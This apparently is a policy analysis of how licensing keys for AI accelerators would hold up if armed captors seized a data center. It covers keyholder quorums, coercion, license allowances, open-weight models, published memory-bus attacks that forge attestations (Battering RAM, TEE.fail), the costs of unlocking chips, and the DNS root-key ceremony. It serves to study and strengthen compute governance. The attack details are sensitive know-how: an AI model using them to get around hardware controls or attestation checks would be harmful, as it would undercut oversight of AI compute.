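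Governments may not accept the safest distribution. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to want enough votes to block changes to the chips' rules alone, since the others might vote to throttle a type of chip or model that one state relies on. States would probably demand the same for licenses. If approval takes k of n votes, blocking takes n − k + 1 (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few). Under a 5-of-9 rule, a state therefore needs five votes for a veto, which is also enough to approve a license alone. A captor who took over a state with a veto could then license any site.

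Under a 7-of-9 rule, three countries with three votes each would all have a veto, but none could sign alone. A captor in one of these countries could therefore stop licenses for the whole world. Aarne and Petrie see a particular danger in an approver that has found a way around the locks on its own chips. It could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

### Forcing a keyholder to sign

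A hardware security module can keep a captor from extracting a key, but it will still sign for an authorized user held at gunpoint. A keyholder abroad is safer, though the captor can still threaten her relatives, the employees trapped in the data center, or the equipment itself. A foreign government can't be held at gunpoint, but it might grant a license in exchange for the release of its citizens.

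The chip designs don't address coercion, so possible defenses have to be inferred from how licensing works. One is a duress code, which a keyholder enters to raise a silent alarm while appearing to cooperate. The code could produce a real license and alert the other keyholders, who would then know to refuse the next one. A fake license wouldn't fool the captor, who could test it on a chip and find out almost at once.

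It may be safer to make the keyholder unable to comply. Her signing device could require a colleague in another country, or wait 48 hours before releasing a signature so that other keyholders can cancel it. A captor then has less reason to threaten her, but only if he knows she can't comply. The procedure should therefore be public, even if the keyholders' names are secret. The waiting period would be hard on lawful operators, since an accelerator that loses power needs a new license before it can work again.

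Keyholders who are free can also help a captor by doing nothing, if their servers sign licenses in bulk. The servers could instead stop signing for a site as soon as any keyholder raises an alarm, and resume only after someone has checked. This wouldn't recover captured keys, but the captor would no longer benefit when other keyholders are slow to act. A false alarm could halt a lawful site, so the suspension would need a time limit.

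Aarne and Petrie propose a way to expose secret signatures, although they have dishonest governments in mind. Each approver's private key would be inside a guarantee processor that puts a serial number or time stamp on everything it signs, so the approver couldn't secretly sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to further research. If the other keyholders could inspect the same kind of record for licenses, they could see that someone had signed for the seized site.

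### How much work an unexpired license allows

Accelerators will normally have some licensed work left when soldiers arrive. Consider a site with 100,000 accelerators that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100 at the precision common in training. If the site achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice, a week's license allows:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

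Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. A captor who arrived just after the weekly renewal would therefore have enough compute for a training run of that size. A captor who arrived at a random time would have, on average, half a week left before the next renewal.

The same site would take very different times to match the training of other models:

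| Model | Released | Epoch AI's estimate of training operations | Time at this site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 19 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 145 days |

Epoch AI labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 148 on Epoch's index of model capability, against 126 for the original GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. Developers now get much more capability from each operation, so the comparison with GPT-4 understates what a week of computing can produce in 2026. But a captor would also need training data, working code and people who could run the job without many failed attempts. Running a finished model is much easier, and a captor could do a great deal of it on a week's license.

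A shorter license leaves the captor less computation. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A license could last no more than 2.9 days if this site is to stay below that figure. An hourly license would limit the captor to about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, less than 1 percent of what a weekly license would allow.

However, the licenses in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* last for days because networks fail. With hourly licenses, an outage of more than an hour would stop lawful work. But the remaining allowance that lets a lawful operator keep computing during an outage also lets a captor keep computing after the keyholders refuse a new license.

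A captor could also make the allowance last longer than intended, because in the embedded design it is used up by operations rather than by time. A week's allowance for 100,000 accelerators would keep 10,000 of them working for ten weeks, if the captor used them in turn and left the idle ones switched on. The total number of operations would be the same, but ten weeks with a smaller system may be more useful to the captor than one week at full speed.

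*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes offline licenses with a budget and an expiry date. The expiry date would limit this kind of rationing, but only if the chip had a clock that the captor couldn't stop or set back.

Since a power cut resets the allowance to zero, a site that loses power three days into a weekly license loses the remaining four days' allowance, about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A captor who controls the grid may not face this risk.

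Ordinary breakdowns would also use up some of the allowance. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would have about 54 interruptions a day. If each led to a restart of a server with eight accelerators, about 430 accelerators a day would lose their allowance, or 3 percent of the site in a week. A captor could tolerate that loss, but a lawful operator would be requesting replacement licenses every day, so keyholders couldn't treat an unscheduled request as a sign of trouble.

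### Keyholders compared

The table applies the five conditions to eight kinds of keyholder. It assumes that the captor controls the country where the data center stands and that chips with a license check exist, which they don't yet. It also assumes that the regulator, the foreign government and the international body hold keys that the chip requires. The others have the powers they usually have now.

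| Keyholder | Hardware checks consent | Key out of reach | Holder safe from coercion | Fails closed | No overriding key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | No | Has no key | Only directors abroad | No | No |
| Domestic regulator | Yes | No | No | Yes | Depends on chipmaker |
| Court | No | Has no key | No | No | No |
| On-site operators | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cloud firm's headquarters | No, software does | If abroad | If abroad | No | No |
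| Chipmaker | Yes, for firmware | If abroad | If abroad | Only if firmware expires | Yes, holds the override |
| Foreign government | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Depends on chipmaker |
| International body | Yes | If keys are abroad | If staff are abroad | Yes | Depends on chipmaker |

A signing key would let the board or the court enforce its decisions, but the captor could still arrest the directors or judges and take the key. The domestic regulator already has that weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention licenses that each device would need from the government of the country where it is meant to operate. After a successful coup, the captor controls that government and can appoint a new head of the licensing agency.

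A cloud firm headquartered abroad can suspend accounts and withhold updates, but only until local administrators replace the access software. The firm may also hesitate to act while its employees are inside the building.

The chipmaker can do more to help a captor than to stop one. Existing chips keep working without a new firmware signature, so the company can't stop machines that are already running by refusing to sign. If it did sign new firmware for the captor, that firmware could remove everyone else's control. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the accelerators in use. A captor who controlled the United States could therefore threaten the people able to override the locks on most of the world's accelerators, including locks that require foreign consent.

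A foreign government passes the test most easily, provided the chipmaker's key is also out of the captor's reach. An international body may do little better than a domestic regulator if its headquarters, signing servers and staff are all in the captor's country. Its advantage comes from keeping keys in several countries, and a treaty could achieve the same by giving keys directly to member states.

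Locks based on location would add another keyholder, the owner of the server that checks the location. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme in which an accelerator locks unless it can verify that it is close enough to an authorized landmark server. Ansari explains that the server measures how long the accelerator takes to answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the accelerator is near. The server's owner could refuse to verify the location of accelerators at a seized site. But the server has to be fairly close, so a captor who controls the country could probably seize it too and keep it running.

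### Open models as a substitute

A foreign keyholder might control only the key to the model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI systems, requires accelerators in protected "Weight Enclaves" to prove their identity and configuration before they receive sensitive data. This requirement could keep a developer's best model from the captor, but the accelerators would still run other models, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

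The most capable open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated the average lag at about three months.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, the four-month lag would be nearly eight months. According to the same analysis, some private tests may exaggerate the lag, because outside companies can run open models badly.

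Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's work on the subject, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. That is little reassurance to potential victims, because another October entry on the list reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

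Locking only the weights would therefore set a captor back by several months but leave the site's full computing power available. A chip lock would take that power away, but the captor could still run open models elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant share of the world's computing capacity will remain outside any hardware controls during a long transition. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year. A chip lock mainly limits how many copies of a model a captor can run at once and how large a model the captor can train.

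### Telling a coup from a lawful recovery

If soldiers seize a data center on Monday and troops loyal to the elected government retake it on Thursday, the same accelerators will request licenses on both days. They will be running the same firmware and approved software, and they cannot detect which group is in the building.

Better attestation wouldn't solve this. *Resourced Authority* points out that attestation can show a particular model used a certain amount of computing, but not whether the result was harmful. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could even tell whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. A chip also can't determine whether the people giving the orders have a legal right to do so, because that depends on constitutions, elections and emergency powers.

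Aarne and Petrie see a possible domestic use for the technology. If a country's armed forces came to consist largely of AI systems, whoever controlled those systems would in effect control the country, and hardware guarantees could help keep them under civilian command. But the hardware could only enforce which keys must sign. If the defense minister held one of them, the hardware would still accept that key after the captor appointed a new minister to hold it.

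The keyholders therefore have to judge who is entitled to use the site, perhaps within days and with poor information. In the 5-of-9 arrangement with four keyholders in the seized country, the captor may force all four to sign. The site will then run if even one of the five keyholders abroad accepts the captor's claim to be the lawful government. If the elected government retakes the site but its four domestic keyholders are dead or in hiding, it needs the consent of all five abroad.

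If every license needed at least two foreign signatures, the captor would have to persuade two foreign keyholders instead of one. But the elected government would also need a second foreign signature in normal times, when its own four keyholders were available. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it concentrates a form of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable. He notes that researchers have suggested sharing the power among several independent jurisdictions but haven't designed such an arrangement in detail.

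Foreign keyholders are useful against a captor because the captor can't command them, but a lawful government can't command them either. They may recognize a friendly junta or describe an unwelcome election result as a coup. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie want agreements of this kind to cover only genuine threats to international security. A coup in one country might not qualify, and the foreign keyholders might then have no mandate to refuse a license. To cover armed seizures, an agreement would have to include them explicitly and specify what evidence the keyholders should consider and how soon they must review a refusal.

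## Laboratory tests: how well locks hold when the attacker has the hardware

A captor who can't obtain a license can attack the machine that requires it. The best public evidence on how such an attack might go comes from confidential computing, because researchers can buy the products and try to break them. In 2025, one team succeeded with a device that cost less than 50 euros and another with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Locks on model weights would depend on this kind of product. A licensed accelerator would work differently, and its resistance to attack is much harder to judge.

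### What manufacturers assume about possession

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a trusted execution environment lets one company run the chip, another secure it, and a customer control the data. The customer can rent a server without letting the cloud company read the data processed on it. In a seizure, the captor replaces the company that runs the chip.

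*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes one such product. SEV-SNP protects virtual machines, the separate software computers into which a cloud company divides a server. It is designed on the assumption that the cloud company's hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, is hostile. A hostile hypervisor can pause a virtual machine or rearrange its memory, but it can't read the contents or secretly change them.

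However, the design relies on whoever physically hosts the running server not to attack the hardware, for example by tapping the connection to the memory or opening the chip. In a commercial cloud, the same company usually hosts the server and operates the hypervisor, so SEV-SNP guards against attacks through that company's software but relies on the company not to attack the hardware. This is reasonable for a business that would lose its customers if they caught it tampering with servers, but armed captors don't have that incentive.

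Nvidia's confidential computing accounts for somewhat more hands-on interference. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines it on the H100. The threat model includes attackers who load different firmware onto an accelerator or pull it out of the server. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside.

Tools built on these products tend to exclude the same attacks from their protections. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about large AI models, runs on H100s and does not cover attacks that tap the memory connection or physically swap accelerators, both of which a captor could attempt.

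None of these products guarantees that a machine will keep running. Asad and colleagues explain that no design could do so against someone who controls the power switch. The products also don't prevent the use of a seized server, since an attacker can wipe it and run other software on it.

### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Server processors encrypt protected data before sending it to separate memory modules. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both 2025 attacks to the same weakness in that encryption. While the encryption key stays the same, identical data stored at the same address always produces identical ciphertext (encrypted data). An observer can therefore learn from repetitions without breaking the cipher.

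*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel accepted this weakness when it moved the technology from personal computers to servers, to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The older system varied its encryption at every write, but Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, the cheaper of the two attacks. KU Leuven reports that it uses a small circuit board, costing less than 50 euros, placed between the processor and the memory. Installing the board takes only limited access to the server's motherboard. The attack extracted protected data from both Intel and AMD servers. According to Intel, it lets an attacker read and write anywhere in the memory that Intel's SGX technology protects, and an attacker could use it to target the keys that sign attestations.

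The same team had already broken AMD's protection in 2024 with an attack called BadRAM, using $10 worth of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. AMD responded by adding a startup check for memory locations that can be reached at more than one address, and the server now reports the result in its attestation. Battering RAM bypassed the fixes that both Intel and AMD had issued for BadRAM.

KU Leuven adds that Battering RAM can be carried out without leaving a trace. If the lawful owners retook a site after a seizure, they couldn't tell by inspection which servers' keys had been extracted, so the safe course would be to treat all the servers as compromised.

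TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company, works on newer servers with DDR5 memory. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts. They also had to modify the server's operating system, which a burglar with no login couldn't do. A captor, however, could force an administrator to provide access.

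Researchers extracted the key used to authenticate attestations from an Intel server that was verified as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports for software running unprotected on any computer. On an AMD server, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the signals traveling to memory.

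The poster summarizing the work doesn't report the theft of AMD's own attestation key. Sakurai notes that Intel's SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where a tap can reach them. AMD signs its attestation reports in a separate processor on the chip. Where a designer keeps a key can therefore matter as much as how well the chip encrypts it.

Neither manufacturer treats these results as failures of its product. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws, for Battering RAM, because its memory encryption was never meant to resist attackers with physical access. AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for planning no mitigation of TEE.fail. This is consistent with what both companies had published earlier, and it means that neither promises to protect a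 keyholder once soldiers are in the building.

Intel recommends an integrity mode in its newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published four weeks after the Battering RAM advisories, lists the processor generations with that mode among those TEE.fail affects. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says that no update can change the encryption engine in existing processors. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

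### What the attacks mean for Nvidia's accelerators

Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on an Intel or AMD processor in the same server and extends that processor's protection to the accelerator, so anyone who breaks into the protected virtual machine on the processor also undermines the accelerator's protection.

TEE.fail showed one way to exploit this dependence. Chuang and colleagues, once they could forge Intel's attestations, presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Their test programs passed the check for Nvidia confidential computing while running without any protection. If an outside keyholder released the key to a model's weights only after checking for approved software and a genuine accelerator, this attack would pass both checks, and the keyholder would send the key to a machine that the captor could read.

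The researchers did not have to break an Nvidia chip to do this, so their result is little evidence of how hard that would be. Each H100 has an identity key that Nvidia burns into the chip during manufacture. Gu and colleagues infer that only one dedicated processor on the chip can read it. A tap on the server's memory would not reach it. Public accounts of TEE.fail describe a borrowed attestation but no stolen Nvidia key.

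Sources disagree about whether weights stay encrypted in the accelerator's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they do, but their study measures performance and assumes the security works. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the hardware in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations controls which programs may read the memory but stores the weights there unencrypted. Encrypting them would slow every memory access. Gu and colleagues also state that data must be unencrypted in the accelerator's memory while the accelerator is working. The account that weights are unencrypted is more convincing because it comes from studies of the protection itself.

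The weights are still hard to reach. An accelerator's main memory is inside the same package as its processor, so there is no socket where a captor could insert a circuit board. Gu and colleagues describe dense layers of connections and warn that trying to open the package would probably ruin the chip. That risk is a strong deterrent for a thief with one accelerator, but a captor with thousands could ruin several hundred while learning how to open the package safely.

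Nvidia can now protect jobs spread over several accelerators, which closes one gap that Ansari described in his April 2026 review. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid ran large models across eight Blackwell accelerators in one server, with encrypted links between them. In well-configured systems, the protection slowed running models by about 1 to 3 percent and training by 10 to 13 percent. They did not measure traffic between servers, which the largest jobs need.

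Overhead is therefore a weaker reason than before to leave weights unprotected. But the benchmark server used an Intel Xeon 6 processor, from a generation that Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. The same configuration would protect a keyholder well against a dishonest administrator, but much less against someone who had seized the hardware.

The attacks are weaker evidence about locks on the chips themselves. An embedded off-switch that stores only a public key contains no secret for a tap to reveal, and it counts its remaining allowance inside the accelerator. TEE.fail and Battering RAM read or redirect traffic outside the processor, so neither alone would add to that allowance or skip the signature check. But a licensing scheme would be vulnerable if it issued new licenses based on reports from the server's main processor, because a captor could forge those reports.

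### Guards as part of the lock

Some users have responded to TEE.fail by checking where a server is. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location tests or lists of individual processors known to be in secure places. Sakurai's TEE Anchor is based on the same idea, that a strictly guarded machine is harder to attack physically.

Every protected processor carries a unique identifying number. The organization that runs a data center signs a certificate for each of its processors' numbers. After checking the server's attestation as usual, a remote customer checks that the number in it matches a certificate from an organization the customer trusts. An attacker with a tapped server at home can't pass it off as one in a cloud company's building, because its number won't match any of the company's certificates. In Sakurai's tests on Intel systems, the additional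 check took about 5 milliseconds.

This works against someone who attacks a machine of their own. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers with physical access to the organization's machines, and makes the organization responsible for guarding those machines. An armed seizure would remove the guards without changing the certificates. The seized servers would keep the same numbers and valid signatures, so every remote customer's check would still succeed. The certificate shows which organization registered the machine, and a customer can only infer from this that the organization still has physical control of it.

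Similar systems have the same limitation. AMD can issue a registered cloud company its own key for signing attestations, and Intel has published a way for owners to endorse their machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a joint register of processors and their locations. Adding a machine takes a majority vote, and the alliance may first require members to visit in person, but a visit doesn't show who controls the building months later.

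Certificates could still help distant keyholders, because TEE Anchor lets the organization withdraw them without waiting for Intel or AMD. If its signing key were abroad, staff there could revoke every certificate for a seized site within minutes of the news. A keyholder who checked the revocation list would refuse to release the weights, even to a machine with a perfectly forged attestation. Revocation would not affect weights already on the site in readable form, and it would fail if the captor also controlled the signing office. Sakurai makes checking the list optional, so a keyholder worried about seizures would have to make it compulsory.

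Gloria Z (2026) writes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that cameras and locked cages discourage a rogue employee in ordinary times, but that extracting keys by tapping the memory is "relatively low-hanging fruit" in the setting of an international treaty, where the opponent is a state. A state that signs a treaty already holds its own chips. After a seizure, the captor also holds the chips and, unlike the state, has no need to hide the extraction.

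### Devices built to resist their holder

Manufacturers of hardware security modules expect a thief to carry the device away and attack it at leisure, so they surround its circuits with sensors and have it erase its keys when they detect a break-in. These modules show how much protection is possible when designers plan for an attacker with the hardware. Confidential computing fails against such an attacker because its designers ruled that attacker out.

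IBM and a company called Private Machines make the four modules rated level 4, the highest FIPS 140 rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of them when Petrie and Aarne counted them in 2025. This is encouraging, but an intelligence service that had broken one would have good reason to keep it secret. The manufacturers also disclose little about their defenses, which Petrie and Aarne think is because the industry relies partly on secrecy, and this keeps independent researchers from testing the devices thoroughly.

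A certification laboratory tests a device against a fixed set of requirements, within a budget and a schedule. A pass therefore doesn't show how long the device would survive in the hands of a state with good equipment and spare units to practice on.

In the best-known failure, researchers at Cambridge extracted an encryption key from an older IBM device, the 4758, by exploiting its banking software, without breaching the enclosure. The sensors had nothing to detect, because the device was doing what its software allowed. Likewise, if the quorum rule in a keyholder's device were flawed, an attacker could get signatures without tampering with the enclosure.

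An enclosure around an accelerator would have to do the same job while also letting out a great deal of heat, and there is little published evidence that it could. Petrie and Aarne describe walls containing a mesh of fine conductors, whose electrical properties change if someone cuts through. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects disturbances in them, but tests of that prototype had used only metal probes, and a captor could use a different material.

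A third approach needs no battery. The device measures tiny irregularities in the enclosure wall and calculates a secret key from them, so any damage to the wall also destroys the key. But the calculation might take seconds, while an active sensor can respond within about a millisecond. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining this approach with active sensors to handle attacks that are too fast for it alone.

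The closest public tests of a check inside a chip were done on products much simpler than AI accelerators. Petrie and Aarne cite a low-budget laser attack on the RP2350, a microcontroller that its maker, Raspberry Pi, had challenged outsiders to break. That chip costs about a dollar and has no sealed enclosure. The attack succeeded, which suggests that an ordinary signature check is not enough on its own, but we can't infer from it how an accelerator with thousands of separate checks would hold up.

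The research that Petrie and Aarne propose would not fill this gap soon. They want a tamper-evident enclosure ready within one to three years, using 2 to 10 person-years of work, and would ideally have outside experts attack it. An enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state would be a separate project, perhaps one for governments with access to classified research. The tamper-evident enclosure would be less useful in a seizure, because captors don't care if their tampering shows.

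### One chip or 100,000

Attacking one machine may be enough to steal a secret that many machines share, but Petrie and Aarne point out that a captor who wants to unlock a whole fleet may have to work on every accelerator.

The computers that verify transactions on Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of about $57 million, share a single master key. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues tampered with only one node, extracted a private key from it, and used that key to obtain the master key. This gave them access to confidential data throughout the network.

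Model weights have the same property, since every accelerator that runs a model needs a readable copy of at least part of it.

Failed attacks are also a bigger problem for a captor who wants to unlock a site than for one who wants to steal the weights. Suppose an attack works on one chip in ten and ruins the other nine. If one successful attack reveals what is needed, a captor who wants the weights has a 90 percent chance of success after trying 22 chips. A captor who wants to unlock a site with 100,000 accelerators ends up with about 10,000 that work and 90,000 that are scrap.

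Time is a further obstacle to unlocking. No one has measured how long it would take to disable a license check on an accelerator, so the following inputs are assumptions. The site has 100,000 chips, each takes one hour to unlock, every attempt succeeds, and the captor has 100 workbenches running day and night:

100,000 chips × 1 hour ÷ 100 workbenches = 1,000 hours ≈ 42 days

Keeping 100 workbenches staffed around the clock takes about 420 technicians working 40 hours a week. A national army might assemble that many skilled people, but a militia almost certainly couldn't. With ten workbenches, the job would take more than a year.

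The estimate changes in proportion to the time per chip. The table keeps the 100 workbenches:

| Time per chip | First 1,000 chips | First 10,000 chips | All 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 4 days | 42 days |
| 8 hours | 3 days | 33 days | 333 days |

A captor could start using the chips before all of them were unlocked. At one hour each, 10,000 accelerators would be ready after four days, enough to run finished models and do some training. If each chip went to work as soon as it was unlocked, at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the site would match the computation behind GPT-4 after about 22 days. By day 42 it would have performed about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. The real figures would be lower, because a training run is awkward to manage on a cluster that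 grows every hour. Even so, the captor would gain control gradually over the 42 days, so it would be misleading to call them a period of safety.

One hour may be far too short an estimate for the embedded design. If a chip had 10,000 security blocks and a technician had to disable them one after another, an hour would allow about a third of a second for each. The estimate makes sense only if the captor can disable most of the blocks at once. An hour could be more than enough for a lock with a single weak point, such as a plug-in card that checks licenses for a whole server.

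Working out the first successful attack could take months, on top of the 42 days, if the captor began only after the seizure. But plotters could do this work beforehand by buying a few accelerators of the same model and practicing on them. Even a well-rehearsed team would unlock only part of the site during a coup decided in days, though an occupation of several months would give it time to finish.

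Some designs would let a captor restore chips without attacking each one separately. One proposal would encrypt the firmware that an accelerator needs, so that a chip whose enclosure had been damaged could no longer read it. All the chips would depend on the same secret firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a captor would have to obtain a readable copy only once to restore every tampered chip, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

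A flaw that software can exploit would remove most of the delay, because the captor could run the same program on all 100,000 accelerators in parallel, without workbenches. Such flaws have appeared in comparable products. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the secret at the root of attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. According to Asad and colleagues, researchers combined several firmware vulnerabilities to get the secret, and could then forge attestation reports on those processors.

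Manufacturers usually fix software flaws with updates, but a captor would not install them. The lock on a seized accelerator would stay as it was on the day of the seizure, while researchers kept publishing new weaknesses. Keyholders could refuse licenses to machines with old firmware, but that would not help once a flaw let the captor run the accelerator without a license. Embedded blocks would be less exposed to such attacks because they perform a fixed task in circuitry and run no firmware.

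No one appears to have published a test of an embedded off-switch in a modern accelerator. Ansari found no working prototype in April 2026, so there was nothing to attack. Until someone builds one and has a team try to defeat it, the figure of one hour per chip will remain a guess. A useful test would need to report how long the first success took, how quickly the team could repeat it, and how many accelerators still worked afterward.

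## Deployed systems: shared keys and remote locks in use

No one has run a data center under compute keys, but engineers have divided control of other valuable equipment for decades. Some of that equipment has had to work without its keyholders, and thieves have reportedly stolen some of it. These cases show where people put the keys in practice, which often differs from where they appear in a diagram of the quorum.

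### Who holds what in the root-zone key ceremony

The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for .org, .jp and every other top-level domain. Verisign, the American company that maintains this list, signs it with its own key so that computers can detect forged entries. A second key, the root key, certifies Verisign's key. Computers around the world store the public half of the root key, so anyone who can use the private half can certify a false signing key that those computers will accept.

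The private half of the key is stored in hardware security modules at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The operator is PTI, an affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names. About four times a year, its staff meet volunteers from several countries at one of the sites to use the key in a filmed ceremony. The volunteers, known as trusted community representatives, have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

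They fall into two groups. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describe what each group holds (IANA is the set of ICANN functions that PTI carries out):

| | Crypto officers | Recovery key share holders |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 for each site | 7 for both sites together |
| What each one holds | A metal key to a safe deposit box | A smart card with a share of an encryption key |
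| Where the smart card is | In the box, inside a safe at the site | In a bank box or similar place near the holder |
| Quorum | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| What the quorum can do | Activate a signing device | Rebuild the key that decrypts backups |

Only the recovery holders have cryptographic shares in their own custody. A crypto officer brings a metal key to the ceremony, opens the box with a staff member who has a second key, and takes out a smart card. The signing device enforces the quorum, since it won't activate until it has read three cards, but all seven cards are in the same room as the device.

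IANA requires each site to store everything needed to activate its devices, so that a ceremony can go ahead even after a disaster. A captor who opened both safes and three boxes would have the device, the cards and the PIN, which is published and the same for every card. In terms of the five conditions for an effective refusal, the hardware checks the officers' consent, but their keys are within the captor's reach.

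PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven trusted people from four roles to reach and activate a device. It puts the chance of finding enough people willing to conspire below one in a million, assuming that 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If each person has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38 percent. The conspirators would also need a ceremony administrator, an internal witness and a controller for each of the two safes. If two people can fill each of these four posts, the chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 9.75 percent for each post. The chance that all five conditions hold is about 1 in 3 million.

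These odds are for a conspiracy among insiders, assuming each one's honesty is independent of the others'. Soldiers can open the safes even if all seven are honest, by threatening the people who know the combinations or by drilling.

The recovery holders would be a more serious obstacle. If a raid caused the signing devices to erase themselves, the captor would still have encrypted backups of the root key. To read them, the captor would need five of the seven shares or a working device from the other site. Three holders could block the first route by refusing to cooperate. But a captor who got one device working would never need the shares, so the stronger quorum protects only the recovery procedure.

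### The safe that had to be drilled

On February 11, 2020, the day before a key signing ceremony was scheduled, staff in El Segundo were replacing old safe locks. One lock accepted its combination, but the bolt didn't move. IANA announced in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the fault did not threaten the safe's contents.

Kim Davies, PTI's president, later reported in *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) that a locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days to drill into the lock and remove the bolt. The safe's unusual materials complicated the work, and the drilling triggered its anti-burglary mechanisms. The team also worried that the few volunteers in town would have to fly home before the work was done.

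APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of those volunteers on the blog of the Asia-Pacific address registry, says the team had expected the job to take a few hours. According to a caption, the safe held a signing device. The locksmith followed the manufacturer's method, for which tools and instructions were readily available. Work began on Friday morning. The safe was open by Saturday afternoon in California, as Davies announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020), and the ceremony took place that evening.

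A skilled worker with permission to open the safe therefore needed a little over a day to do so. A captor would also need the cards from the second safe. If that one took as long, two crews could open both in about 20 working hours, and one crew in about 40. They would still have to open the deposit boxes. Davies notes that the operator had earlier drilled the boxes of two departing representatives. IANA has written procedures for forcing open a safe and a box.

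A day's delay might give police enough time to arrive if a small group attacked, but it would make little difference to a captor who expected to hold the site for weeks.

### A ceremony without the representatives

Two months later, the pandemic kept most of the keyholders from traveling to the next ceremony, due in Culpeper on April 23, 2020. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) lists the board's options in order of preference. Staff could hold the ceremony as planned, hold it with only the keyholders living in the United States, or hold it in Los Angeles with hardly anyone but staff present. If all of these failed, ICANN would stop signing the root zone and ask network operators everywhere to turn off their signature checks.

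The board explained that the sites were "expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" in a disaster. In March, Davies had proposed using three representatives' credentials, by either collecting their box keys in advance or drilling their boxes. Sergey Myasoedov replied on a mailing list that opening the boxes without the representatives there would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

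ICANN settled on a compromise. Four of the seven representatives sent their credentials to substitutes in Los Angeles, and ICANN and PTI staff carried out the ceremony in El Segundo. The representatives watched by video and could interrupt. According to Davies, it was a success.

The representatives had agreed to this, so nobody overruled them, but the episode shows that the operator could relax the rule requiring their physical presence. The devices accepted the cards no matter who had taken them out of the boxes. If the representatives had refused, staff could still have drilled, and the signatures would have been just as valid. The officers can't withhold anything the device needs, but they can object publicly, which is useful against a dishonest operator who depends on public trust.

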